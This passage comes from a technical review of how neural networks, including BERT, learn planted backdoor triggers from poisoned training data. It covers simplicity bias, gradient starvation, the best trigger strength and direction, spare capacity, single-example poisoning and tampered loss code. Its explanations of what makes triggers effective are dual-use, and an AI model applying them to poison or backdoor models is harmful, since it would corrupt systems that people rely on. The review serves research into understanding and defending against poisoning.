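Li and Liu then estimate how long the network takes to pick up each pattern. Leaving out constants, the times are

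clean features: K / ((1 − ρ)·σ₀·|u|³)

trigger: 1 / (ρ·σ₀·|v|³)

where |u| and |v| are the lengths of a clean feature and of the trigger (v is not a unit vector here), and σ₀ is the scale of the random starting weights. The network learns the trigger first if (|v|/|u|)³ is much larger than 1/(ρK). Strength matters even more than in the logistic example, where it entered squared. The extra power comes from the cubic function, which gives a filter almost no gradient until it responds to a pattern, so a pattern that the random starting weights already respond to more strongly has a head start.

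The theorem assumes that the trigger is orthogonal to every clean feature, that the network is overparameterised, and that the poisoned examples are a small but not vanishing share of the data. Under these conditions, the network reaches a high attack success rate before it reaches high clean accuracy. Li and Liu tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned using BadNets. During the first five epochs, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and the gradient from poisoned images had a larger norm.

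They also trained networks on MNIST with various training-set sizes and poisoning rates, and recorded the epoch after which the attack success rate stayed above 95%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, this took 19 epochs with 4,000 training images and 9 epochs with 10,000. An epoch on the larger set has two and a half times as many gradient steps, so the number of steps was similar, as the formula for the trigger implies. The formula is less accurate when the poisoning rate changes. It predicts that cutting the rate from 10% to 2% would multiply the time by five, but with 10,000 images the time only doubled, to 18 epochs. The network had processed about 9,000 stamped images by then at the higher rate and only 3,600 at the lower one. A higher poisoning rate therefore speeds up learning, but some of the extra poisoned images are redundant.

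The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned images. For four of the five training-set sizes, the lowest tested poisoning rate that raised attack success above 95% amounted to 160 to 200 poisoned images. In the smallest set, which had 2,000 images, 200 poisoned images gave a success rate of only 69%.

### Simplicity bias

A broader idea is that gradient descent favours simple features whatever their origin. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made this testable in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by measuring a feature's simplicity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible using that feature. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie on one side of a point and all negative examples on the other, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

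When several features each predicted the label perfectly, the networks tested used only the simplest. In an experiment with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, scrambling all the complex features made no difference to how well the network separated the classes, while scrambling the simple one reduced its performance to chance. Networks still relied on the simple feature when it was noisy, reaching about 95% accuracy when they could have reached 100% with the complex features.

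They found the same with images. Each picture in one class had a handwritten 0 above an automobile, and each picture in the other had a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pictures by the digit and ignored the vehicle, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when they were the only cue.

A fixed patch is about as simple as a feature can be, so simplicity bias predicts that a network will use it wherever it helps. But Shah and colleagues mention backdoors only in passing, and in their datasets both features predict the label of every example. In a dirty-label attack, the grid is absent from most images, and where it is present the object points to a different label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) notes that most work on simplicity bias covers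 features that serve one task redundantly, not networks that have to compute several things. On poisoned data, the network can't ignore objects altogether, as the strong form of the bias would predict, because the grid doesn't help it classify the unstamped images.

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) comes closer to the backdoor case by using data in which the simple feature only narrows down the label. For example, a picture with the digit 1 always showed either an automobile or a cat. The trained network first used the digit to narrow down the classes, then used the photograph to choose between those left. When Du paired the digit 1 with photographs of dogs, which never happened in training, the network classified 99% of them as cats. Du also replaced the digits with white corner patches and the photographs with handwritten digits, and the network used the two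 features in the same way.

A backdoored network's behaviour fits this pattern because the grid takes priority over the object. However, every image in Du's datasets had the simple feature and a correct label. The order also comes from the finished network's predictions, not from when it learned each feature.

Some evidence connects simplicity with faster learning. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found that training made simple features grow faster than complex ones, rather than erasing the complex ones directly. Eventually, a linear model built on the network could use the complex features only with weights about 50 times larger than normal. A similar difference in growth would lead a network to learn a trigger patch before it learned to recognize objects.

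The bias is harder to apply to other triggers because there is no agreed measure of simplicity. Counting straight pieces works for artificial data, but it is unclear how to count them for a slight warp or a change of painting style. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity more generally, by whether the network's output depends on only a few directions in its input. A fixed patch is also very simple by that measure. Unless researchers calculate a simplicity score for each kind of trigger before training, they risk calling a trigger simple only because the network learned it early.

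### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation occurs when learning one useful feature keeps a network from learning others. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^margin). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once an easy feature has given an example a large margin, the example contributes almost nothing more to training, so the network learns little from its other features.

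*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines this effect formally. It treats a very wide network as a linear function of its parameters and breaks the training data into independent features, each with a strength that reflects how large and how common it is. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. The paper proves that for two classes and two features that overlap slightly in the same examples, the stronger feature always starves the weaker one under cross-entropy loss.

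The experiments used natural and artificial shortcuts. In one, a network had to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest, and the digits' colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. In the test images the colours were mostly reversed, and accuracy was 23.7%. A penalty on large outputs keeps the network from becoming too confident through one feature alone. With this penalty, the network still learned the colour but also learned the shapes, and test accuracy rose to 68.4%.

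The experiments did not include planted triggers, but the theory fairly clearly implies that once a network has learned the grid, the poisoned images should mostly stop affecting its weights. Their false labels would then no longer interfere with learning the clean features, and the network could keep learning about objects from the unstamped images. This would help explain why clean accuracy usually falls so little. The theory does not explain why the network learns the grid first, however, because it assumes from the start that one feature is stronger or faster to learn.

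*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term "gradient starvation", considers a class in which every example has one feature and only some also have a second. Learning the common feature leaves little gradient for the rare one. A clean-label attack has this structure. Every airplane looks like an airplane and only some carry the grid, so the network should learn to recognise airplanes first, and the stamped ones then provide little gradient for learning the grid. This would explain why Barni and colleagues' attack weakened when too few of the target digit's images carried the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, by contrast, learning what frogs look like increases the loss on a stamped frog labelled "airplane", so the gradient for the grid grows.

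### Low-frequency functions

Networks also tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones. Any function can be broken down into waves, and the low-frequency waves change slowly as the input changes. Several theoretical and experimental studies have found that gradient descent fits these first. All stamped inputs should get the same output, and a constant function has the lowest possible frequency.

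Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation directly on triggers in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*. They trained BERT, an early language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was either a meaningless word such as "cf" or a fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie. During training, they split the model's outputs into low-frequency and high-frequency parts, separately for clean and poisoned sentences.

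For poisoned sentences, nearly all of the output was low-frequency throughout training. The high-frequency share was typically about a hundredth of the share for clean sentences, which grew as training went on. After some early fluctuation, the error in the low-frequency part also fell much faster for poisoned sentences than for clean ones. *ProtegoFed* (2026), which describes a defence for language models trained across many organisations, relies on this difference to separate poisoned data from clean data.

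The measurement is less conclusive than it looks because the clean sentences had two possible labels and the poisoned ones had only one, so the outputs for poisoned sentences were bound to vary less. Clean sentences with a single label might look just as smooth. A better test would compare the poisoned sentences with only the clean positive ones.

A backdoor can also be seen as a high-frequency function, because adding a faint trigger barely changes the input but has to change the output completely. Measuring the poisoned inputs separately misses this jump, which lies between inputs with and without the trigger. If the jump matters, fainter triggers should take longer to learn, and Wu, Chen and colleagues found this for overlays and stripes. A preference for low frequencies can therefore favour the trigger or count against it, depending on which inputs the measurement includes.

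Frequency here describes the rule the network learns, not the trigger's appearance. A black-and-white grid is a high-frequency image because it is full of sharp edges, but the rule that links it to "airplane" can be a low-frequency function on the stamped images.

### Why the strongest trigger can leave the weakest backdoor

The one-step calculation covers only the start of training, but Flynn and colleagues work out where training ends. In their model, each class is a Gaussian cloud centred on μ or −μ, with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how widely the data vary in each direction. As before, the attacker takes examples from the negative class, adds a·v and relabels them. The classifier is linear, with a penalty λ on large weights. The number of input dimensions p and the number of examples n are both large, with a fixed ratio κ = p/n that can be above 1, the overparameterised case.

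The trigger's strength varies in training but stays fixed at test time. This matches many real attacks. For example, an attacker who edits training images can make the trigger as strong as they like, but a sticker on a stop sign has practical size limits.

The quantity of interest is the alignment between the trained weights and the trigger direction, v·w. For squared loss, which penalises any margin above or below 1, and a trigger direction unrelated to μ, Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment is approximately

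A·a / (B + C·a²)

Here B and C are constants, not the losses written with those letters earlier. Let R be the matrix (λI + τΣ)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and τ is a number that depends on the amount of data and equals 1 when data are unlimited. Write m for μᵀRμ and g for vᵀRv. Then

A = τρg·(1 + 2(1 − ρ)τm)

B = 1 + τm

C = τρg·(1 + (1 − ρ)τm)

For weak triggers the a² term hardly matters, and the alignment grows in proportion to a, just as it does after one gradient step. It peaks at a = √(B/C) and then declines towards zero, because a stronger trigger needs less alignment to fit the poisoned training examples. The trigger adds a times the alignment to each example's margin. To reach a margin of 1, it has to cancel the rest of the input, which points to the negative class, and then add 1. A very strong trigger does this with a tiny weight, so the classifier doesn't need a larger one.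 A weaker trigger at test time then produces too little response.

In the earlier example, with ρ = 0.05, |μ| = 1, unit variance in every direction, unlimited data and almost no penalty on the weights, the formula becomes 0.145a/(2 + 0.0975a²), which peaks at about a = 4.5. If the attacker trains with a trigger of that strength and tests at strength 5, the attack succeeds about 76% of the time. Training at strength 20 and testing at 5 cuts this to about 39%. The classifier has still learned the strong trigger very well, since the attack succeeds about 97% of the time when tested at strength 20.

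Flynn and colleagues have no such closed formula for logistic loss, but they prove that the alignment again peaks at a finite strength and then falls towards zero, at a rate of order log(a)/a or faster. It falls because easy poisoned examples have large margins and almost no gradient, an effect close to gradient starvation.

A stronger trigger improves accuracy on the clean task. The poisoned examples interfere less with the weights along μ, and the alignment with μ rises towards its value without poisoning. With unlimited data this would hardly affect accuracy, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. With limited data, the weights also contain random noise from the particular training sample, and clean accuracy rises because the alignment with μ is larger relative to that noise. Flynn and colleagues estimated that this noise accounted for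 about 20% of the variance in the classifier's output on CIFAR-10 airplanes and automobiles, and the trigger for less than 1%.

They tested the predictions on a ResNet-18, which is far from linear, using the same two classes. They poisoned 5% of the data with a 2-by-2 patch in the top left corner and trained with 20 patch strengths between 0 and 1.5, each on 25 random splits of the data. The patch strength at test time was always 0.5, which brightens each colour value in the patch by about 14% of the full range. As the training strength increased, clean accuracy rose, while the attack success rate peaked and then declined.

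These results come from trained classifiers, but they affect how one should read learning curves. A trigger may quickly drive the poisoned loss to zero with only a small change to the weights. The trigger the network fits fastest need not be the one it responds to most strongly at a given test strength.

### The best direction for a trigger

For a fixed strength, the formula depends on the trigger's direction only through g, which is largest where the data vary least. The classifier can put weight on such a direction without adding much noise to its output for clean inputs. Flynn and colleagues also tested this on the ResNet-18 with triggers along 20 directions of different variance, and the attack worked best along the low-variance ones. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the low-variance directions tend to be fine patterns of alternating light and dark.

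*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) had reached the same conclusion by deriving upper and lower bounds on a poisoned model's error, both for clean inputs and for inputs with the trigger. For Gaussian data, the bounds imply that a trigger is most effective in the direction where the data vary least. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction is enough, given a sufficiently flexible model and enough data. This may explain why some triggers work even though people cannot see them.

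The paper's simulation is a weak test of the direction result. It used two clouds of points in a plane, and the attack worked best when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the clouds. That was also the direction of smaller variance, so the simulation can't separate the benefit of low variance from the benefit of avoiding the feature that distinguishes the classes. The ResNet-18 experiment is better evidence because it used 20 directions.

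The two papers seem to disagree about trigger strength. Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger trigger always helps the attacker, but in their analysis the training and test triggers change together, so a small weight on a strong trigger does no harm. When they raised the pixel value of a 3-by-3 patch on CIFAR-10 from 1 to 30, on a scale up to 255, accuracy on stamped images (measured against the target class) rose from 51% to 99%. Clean accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, in line with Flynn and colleagues' prediction. However, pixel value is a poor measure of strength on CIFAR-10, because even a nearly black patch changes a bright corner a lot. It is a better measure on MNIST, where the corners are already black, and there accuracy on stamped images rose from 72% to 99%.

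The preference for low-variance directions is compatible with what is known about natural shortcuts, because variance plays a different role in the two cases. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies data with one feature that determines the label and a second, such as the background of a photograph, that merely tends to accompany the first. The paper links the second feature's simplicity to a large variance. A background can influence a model only by differing between images, so its variance is the signal. For a trigger, the signal is the planted shift a·v, and the variance of the clean data along v is noise that could hide it. In both cases, a feature has the advantage when its signal is large compared with the other variation in the same direction.

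## Why spare capacity lets one network hold both rules

Gradient descent can learn a trigger alongside the clean task only if some setting of the weights satisfies both. A two-weight model is enough to show when such a setting exists.

Suppose the clean data are two points, (1, 0) labeled positive and (−1, 0) labeled negative. The attacker adds the trigger, (0, 2), to the negative point, which gives (−1, 2), and labels the result positive. A linear classifier with weights (1, 1) predicts the sign of the coordinates' sum. The sums are 1 and −1 for the clean points and 1 for the triggered point, so the classifier fits all three labels. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate can't fit all three, because it makes the same prediction for (−1, 0) and (−1, 2).

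The second coordinate is 0 for every clean point, so changing its weight affects no clean prediction, and any value above 0.5 installs the backdoor. This freedom to change the weight is the spare capacity, and it doesn't require many weights. The same two weights would still work with a million clean points on the line between (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021) defined this idea formally in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They consider a task with two labels and a learner that picks, from a fixed class of classifiers, any classifier with the fewest errors on the training data. One classifier in the class, the true classifier, labels every input correctly. The attacker chooses from a set of allowed triggers, none of which changes the correct label of a clean input.

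The memorisation capacity is the largest number k of separate, non-empty sets of inputs that the class can label freely. This means that for each of the 2^k ways of assigning one label to each set, the class contains a classifier that

- gives every input in each set its assigned label, and
- agrees with the true classifier on clean data with probability 1.

In the example, the set containing only (−1, 2) qualifies, because weights (1, 0) label that point negative, weights (1, 1) label it positive, and both classify the clean points correctly. To analyse attacks, Manoj and Blum count only the sets that an allowed trigger can produce. Each of these sets contains every input from outside the target class, with the trigger added.

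Manoj and Blum prove two theorems about this quantity. The first is that a capacity of at least 1 is enough for a backdoor. If the class of classifiers can give the stamped inputs either label, some classifier in it fits every clean and poisoned example, so a learner that minimises training error will make no errors on either group. With enough examples, a classifier that makes no errors on a sample also makes few errors on new inputs from the same source. They apply this standard result once to the clean inputs and once to the stamped ones. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k triggers at once.

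The number of poisoned examples needed is on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε, where ε is the share of stamped inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. This number does not depend on the size of the clean dataset, so the poisoning rate can be arbitrarily small if the dataset is large enough.

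The second theorem is that a capacity of at least 1 is also necessary. Suppose an attacker can make the attack as accurate as they like on both clean and stamped inputs. If the stamped inputs had positive probability in the clean data, mislabelling them would lower clean accuracy by a fixed amount, which contradicts the assumption. The stamped inputs must therefore have probability zero in the clean data. The true classifier gives them their correct label and the backdoored one gives them the target label, so the class can label them either way.

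The formula greatly overestimates how many poisoned examples an attack needs in practice. A linear classifier that reads the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has a VC dimension of about 3,072. For a 1% failure rate, V/ε alone is about 307,000, six times the size of the training set, while many real attacks need only a few hundred images. Manoj and Blum also note that arguments of this kind cannot explain why neural networks do well on new data.

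### Unused directions and nearly unused ones

Their main linear example generalises the two points in the plane. If inputs have d coordinates but the clean data lie in a subspace of s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. The proof takes the true classifier's weights and adds a large weight along each unused direction. These extra weights have no effect on clean inputs, but they outweigh the original weights when an input contains a trigger in one of those directions.

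The attacker may not need to know which directions the clean data leaves unused. When d is large enough compared with s, a random direction lies almost entirely outside the clean data's subspace, and Manoj and Blum prove that it works as a trigger with high probability.

They also give a case with zero capacity, in which the clean data fill a solid convex region, no trigger can move an input out of that region, and the learner uses linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Any change to the boundary then mislabels some clean inputs.

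Even when the capacity is zero, a backdoor may reduce accuracy on clean data only slightly. Suppose the clean points of the first example are spread over a thin rectangle, with the first coordinate uniform between −1 and 1 and the second uniform between −0.01 and 0.01. The correct label is the sign of the first coordinate. Among linear classifiers through the origin, only those with weights proportional to (1, 0) label every clean point correctly, so the capacity is zero. But weights (1, 1) mislabel just 0.25% of the clean points and still send every stamped negative point to the positive class. The second theorem rules out only backdoors that leave clean accuracy unchanged, and an attacker can settle for one that lowers it too little to notice. For real data, it is therefore more useful to measure how much clean accuracy is lost by using a given trigger direction. Low-variance directions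 are preferred for the same reason, since using them usually changes few predictions on clean data.

Limiting the size of the weights can also remove spare capacity. In the first example, weights (1, 0), which have length 1, give both clean points a margin of 1. To give the stamped point the same margin, the learner needs weights (1, 1), which have length 1.41. If the length is capped at 1, the learner cannot fit all three points with that margin.

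Manoj and Blum prove a general version for triggers no longer than the distance between the clean data and the best boundary. The trigger must raise a negative example's output from −1 or below to +1 or above, so the length of the weight vector times the length of the trigger must be at least 2. If the weights are limited tightly enough, a short trigger cannot do this, and some training errors remain. Those errors could be a sign that something is wrong with the data.

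Manoj and Blum use "memorisation" in an unusual sense. Ordinarily, a network memorises a training example if its answer depends on having seen that example. Manoj and Blum's classifier "memorises" a set of inputs by giving them all the same label, including inputs that were never in the training data, so even a perfectly general rule about a grid counts as memorisation.

### One poisoned example

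Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Earlier proofs for one example assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or their exact distribution. Their proof assumes that the attacker knows only general facts, such as the number of training examples n, the greatest length R of a clean input, the learning algorithm, and a limit M on the size of the model's outputs.

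The poisoned example is the trigger pattern alone, not a photograph stamped with it. The pattern is a vector p of length r in a random direction, and the example has a positive label. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of p to an input.

The proof for linear classifiers is short. Suppose training minimises

½|w|² + c·Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x))

where y is the label of input x and c sets how much fitting the data counts against keeping the weights small. At the minimum, each example with a margin below 1 contributes c times its label times its input to w. If p had a margin below 1, its own contribution would raise that margin by c·r². Let ε now be the largest cosine, in absolute value, between p and any clean input. Each clean example can then lower p's margin by at most c·ε·R·r, so the margin would be at least

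c·(r² − nεRr)

If r is large enough to make this greater than 1, the supposition leads to a contradiction, so p must have a margin of at least 1. Adding M·p to any clean input then raises its output by at least M, enough to make even the most negative output non-negative.

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost every other direction, which keeps ε small, but the guarantee still requires a large r. For 1,000 images with 784 pixels each, a 95% guarantee requires ε to be about 0.14, and r must then be about 140 times the length of the longest clean image. r has to be this large because the proof covers the very unlikely case in which all 1,000 clean examples counteract the poisoned one at once. If the attacker knows a direction at right angles to all the clean data, ε is zero and r only has to exceed 1/√c.

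In that case the poisoned classifier gives exactly the same answers on clean inputs as one trained without p. The penalty on the weights and the fit to the data each split into a part along p and a part at right angles to it, so training solves two separate problems.

For other data, Peinemann and colleagues show that

clean risk ≤ (poisoned-data risk) / (1 − 1/n)

where risk is the expected gap between the trained model and the best possible one. With 1,000 examples the factor is only 1.001. The bound is weaker than it looks, however, because it says nothing about how large the risk on the poisoned data is. It also assumes that every training example is drawn at random from a mixture in which the poisoned example has probability 1/n. About 37% of training sets drawn this way would not contain it.

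The theorem for neural networks needs more assumptions. It covers ReLU networks (which replace negative values with zero between layers) without added constants. The layers must be very wide, and training must leave the weights close to their random starting values. The proof tracks the angle between p and the clean inputs through each layer to ensure that p keeps enough influence on its own output. In practice, the weights of many networks move much further from their starting values than the theorem allows.

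In experiments on seven datasets, one poisoned example gave a perfect attack, usually with little or no loss on the clean task. The patterns that worked were much shorter than the theory requires. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, but the pattern added at test time was about four times as long, which a sticker could not achieve. Peinemann and colleagues deliberately do not consider whether a defender would notice.

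The attacker's freedom to use a strong pattern at test time matters a great deal. Even without poisoning, an attacker who knows a linear classifier's weights can flip any of its predictions by adding a long enough vector along them. Poisoning lets the attacker choose the direction in advance and use a shorter vector.

### Which solution training chooses

These results show that a model can hold both rules, but a large network could also reach zero training error by memorising each poisoned example separately. The solution that training reaches depends on its other biases, and one well-supported candidate is a bias towards small weights.

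Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, used this idea to explain why larger models can rely more on a shortcut. In their CelebA experiment, models had to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender was the shortcut because few of the blond people were men. In Waterbirds, models had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut was the background, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. They measured the error on the combination of label and shortcut where the model did worst, such as blond men.

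Training gave rare groups more weight, so that each group counted equally. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the model was a linear classifier trained on random features of the images. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, and models that fitted all the training data had errors of at least 42.4%. Average error, by contrast, fell as models got larger on both datasets.

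The large models made no errors on blond men in training but many in testing, so they had apparently memorised the training examples. Sagawa and colleagues explain why this can be the cheaper option with a linear model that has three kinds of input:

- a core feature, which reflects the true label but is noisy,
- a shortcut, which is much less noisy but disagrees with the label in a minority of examples, and
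- a large number of pure noise features.

With enough noise features, each example has a nearly unique noise pattern. The model can memorise an example by putting weight on its pattern, and doing so hardly affects any other example. If the noise patterns have squared length σ², changing one example's output by m this way adds m²/σ² to the squared length of the weights.

Gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually approaches the direction of the shortest weights that fit all the data with a margin of 1. If the minority is small enough, those weights use the shortcut, because a model that uses it has to memorise only the minority examples. The squared length of that model's weights is at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of minority examples. A model that uses the core feature has to memorise every example on which that feature is too noisy, which is a fixed share of the whole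 dataset.

The theorem applies only to extremely imbalanced data, with at most one minority example in 2,001. Under its conditions, a sufficiently overparameterised model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, which is worse than random guessing, while a model without noise features can have an error below one quarter.

The effect also appeared in simulations with milder imbalance. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority, the lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the data. For very large models, worst-group error levelled off at about 55%. Larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were equally common or when the shortcut carried no information. Removing majority examples from the real datasets until the groups were equal in size had a similar benefit. On CelebA this left only 3.4% of the data, but a large network then reached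 a worst-group error of 15.1%.

### The price of a trigger

The same calculation applies to planted triggers, although Sagawa and colleagues did not study them. The example here is original to this report. Suppose a linear model already gives every clean example a margin of 1, and the attacker adds k poisoned examples with a trigger of strength a. Each poisoned example comes from the negative class, so the model's output on it starts at −1 and has to rise to +1, a change of 2.

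The model can get that change from a weight of 2/a along the trigger, which adds 4/a² to the squared length of the weights no matter how many poisoned examples there are. Or it can memorise them one by one, which adds 4k/σ². The trigger rule is cheaper when

k·a² > σ²

The shortest solution is actually a mixture. If a weight u along the trigger supplies part of the change and memorisation supplies the rest, the added squared length is u² + k(2 − au)²/σ². This is smallest when

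au = 2q/(1 + q), where q = k·a²/σ²

Only the trigger weight raises the output for a new stamped input, because the model has not memorised that input. The output is −1 + au, which is positive exactly when q is greater than 1. This is also the condition under which learning the trigger requires a smaller weight norm than memorising the poisoned examples. With σ² = 100, the attacker needs more than 100 poisoned examples if the trigger strength a is 1, and more than 25 if it is 2.

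The condition depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the dataset. This fits Li and Liu's MNIST experiments, where the number of poisoned images needed was mostly similar across training sets of different sizes. The calculation leaves out a lot, including any variation in the clean data along the trigger, and it describes the result of very long training rather than the first epochs. But it gives one reason why an overparameterised model would learn a general rule about a grid when it could have memorised the stamped images.

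Unlike Sagawa's shortcuts, the trigger rule in ordinary dirty-label poisoning has no exceptions for the network to memorise, because every stamped training image has the target label. In CelebA, some blond people are men, and these exceptions raise the loss of a model that relies on gender.

### The backdoor learning slope

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how readily a model takes up a backdoor as the poisoned data gain influence. They train on

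(clean loss) + β·(poisoned loss) + λ·(penalty on large weights)

and raise β from 0, where the poisoned examples have no effect, to 1, where they count fully. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on stamped test inputs, measured against the attacker's label, as β rises. The backdoor learning slope is the steepness of this curve at β = 0, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

slope = −(2/π)·arctan(dL/dβ)

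where L is the loss on stamped test inputs. A value near 1 means that the model learns the backdoor as soon as the poisoned data have any weight. A value near 0 means that it barely responds. The slope describes a series of fully trained models, so it is not a measure of how many epochs a network needs to learn the trigger.

For models with a single best solution, the derivative has a formula:

dL/dβ = −∇L · H⁻¹ · ∇P

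Here P is the loss on the poisoned training examples, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, which describes how strongly training resists a change to the weights in each direction. The clean loss is flat in directions the clean data never use, so only the penalty resists change there. If the penalty is the squared length of the weights, that resistance is 2λ, so cutting λ by a factor of ten makes the initial response ten times as fast. The clean loss adds resistance in the directions the clean data use, so the slope is a measure of how much spare capacity the trigger can reach.

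Cinà and colleagues tested linear classifiers and more flexible kernel classifiers on pairs of classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 or airplanes and frogs, with 1,500 training images per pair. The classifiers learned the backdoor faster when regularisation was weaker, when more examples were poisoned, and when the trigger was larger or more visible. Kernel classifiers also learned it faster when the kernel allowed a more sharply curved boundary.

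Some settings gave high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate, mostly in models with strong regularisation and smooth decision boundaries. Those models could learn the clean task but could not also learn the trigger. The range of safe settings shrank when the trigger was larger or more visible, so a setting that resists one attack may fail against a stronger one.

In the same experiments, linear classifiers developed longer weight vectors as they learned the backdoor, consistent with the two-point example. The most flexible kernel classifiers learned it without much growth in their weights.

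The slope is less informative for deep networks. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, and estimated the slope by raising β from 0 to 0.01. Every estimate was between 0.9955 and 0.9992. ResNet-18 had the same slope, 0.9955, in two settings, although the attack succeeded 42% of the time in one and 88% in the other.

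### Does overparameterisation cause backdoors?

The same experiment compares two model sizes directly. The larger network was more vulnerable in all four settings:

| Poisoning rate | Epochs | Attack success, ResNet-18 | Attack success, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
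| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% | 97.2% | 98.9% |

This is some evidence that size matters, but not that overparameterisation is the cause. Both networks have more than ten million parameters and are heavily overparameterised for a dataset of this size, so the comparison includes no network below the threshold. The networks also differ in design. The attack moved each class to the next one on the list instead of using a single target class, so a network had to recognise both the trigger and the object. ResNet-50 recognised objects better, which would help it with this attack even if it were no better at learning triggers.

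Even models too small to fit arbitrary labels can learn a backdoor, so overparameterisation is not necessary. Peinemann and colleagues backdoored a linear spam filter that had 57 input attributes and about 2,000 training examples. Cinà and colleagues' linear digit classifiers took 784 pixels as input and had 1,500 training images, too many for them to fit every possible labelling. They could still learn the trigger when regularisation was weak. Flynn and colleagues' theory also predicts that a linear classifier responds to the trigger both above and below the overparameterisation threshold.

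The single neuron studied by Seddik and Seddik is the clearest case because they assume unlimited training data, which means that no model with a fixed number of parameters is overparameterised. The neuron still learns the backdoor, and the loss of clean accuracy shrinks with the square of the poisoning rate, so dividing the rate by ten divides the loss by about a hundred. At low poisoning rates, however, the attack's success rate has a ceiling, which is 97.7% when the trigger is at right angles to the class difference and the best clean classifier separates the classes with 84% accuracy.

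Their analysis also shows that extra capacity helps the attacker only if that capacity can respond to the trigger. The neuron has a quadratic term that measures the input along one direction. If that direction is at right angles to the trigger, training sets the term's weight to exactly zero. A random, frozen direction is nearly as useless in high dimensions. When the direction adapts to the data, a much weaker trigger is enough.

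Neural networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 also needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate when they could adapt their internal features than when those features were frozen. Freezing the features also reduces the number of weights that training can change, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of having more trainable weights.

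Overparameterisation is not enough to ensure that a classifier learns a trigger. A kernel classifier with a sharply curved boundary can fit any labelling of distinct training points, but strong regularisation can stop the same kind of classifier from learning a trigger. Regularisation leaves the number of parameters unchanged but penalises their use.

Sagawa and colleagues' results do not support the strong claim. Larger models did worse on rare groups only when training gave those groups extra weight. With ordinary training, the error on the worst group was high at every size, so small models relied on the shortcut too. The extra weight increased the loss from rare examples that contradicted the shortcut. Small models could no longer reduce the loss enough by relying on the shortcut, whereas large models could keep using it and memorise the exceptions. Poisoned data usually contain no such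 exceptions, and victims normally train without special weights. Model size should therefore matter less for a planted trigger than it did for gender or background in those experiments.

A direct test would be to train networks of one design at many widths, from too narrow to fit the poisoned training set to far wider than necessary, using the same images and regularisation. If the attack success rate rose sharply at the width where the network first fits every label, overparameterisation would explain much of the attack's success. The results for small models suggest that the rise would come at a smaller width, once the network can represent the trigger without losing much accuracy on the clean task.

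## How the two tasks share one set of weights

A network with spare capacity can hold both rules, but learning one might still disturb the other. Both tasks use the same layers and labels, and they call for different answers to the same stamped picture. Some researchers describe the tasks as conflicting objectives that training has to balance, while others describe them as nearly independent, with weight updates at right angles to each other.

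### Balancing the two losses

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, considered an attacker who tampers with the code that calculates the training loss but never sees the data or the finished network. During training, the code makes stamped copies of some of the inputs, calculates a separate loss for each task and returns

α₀·(clean loss) + α₁·(backdoor loss)

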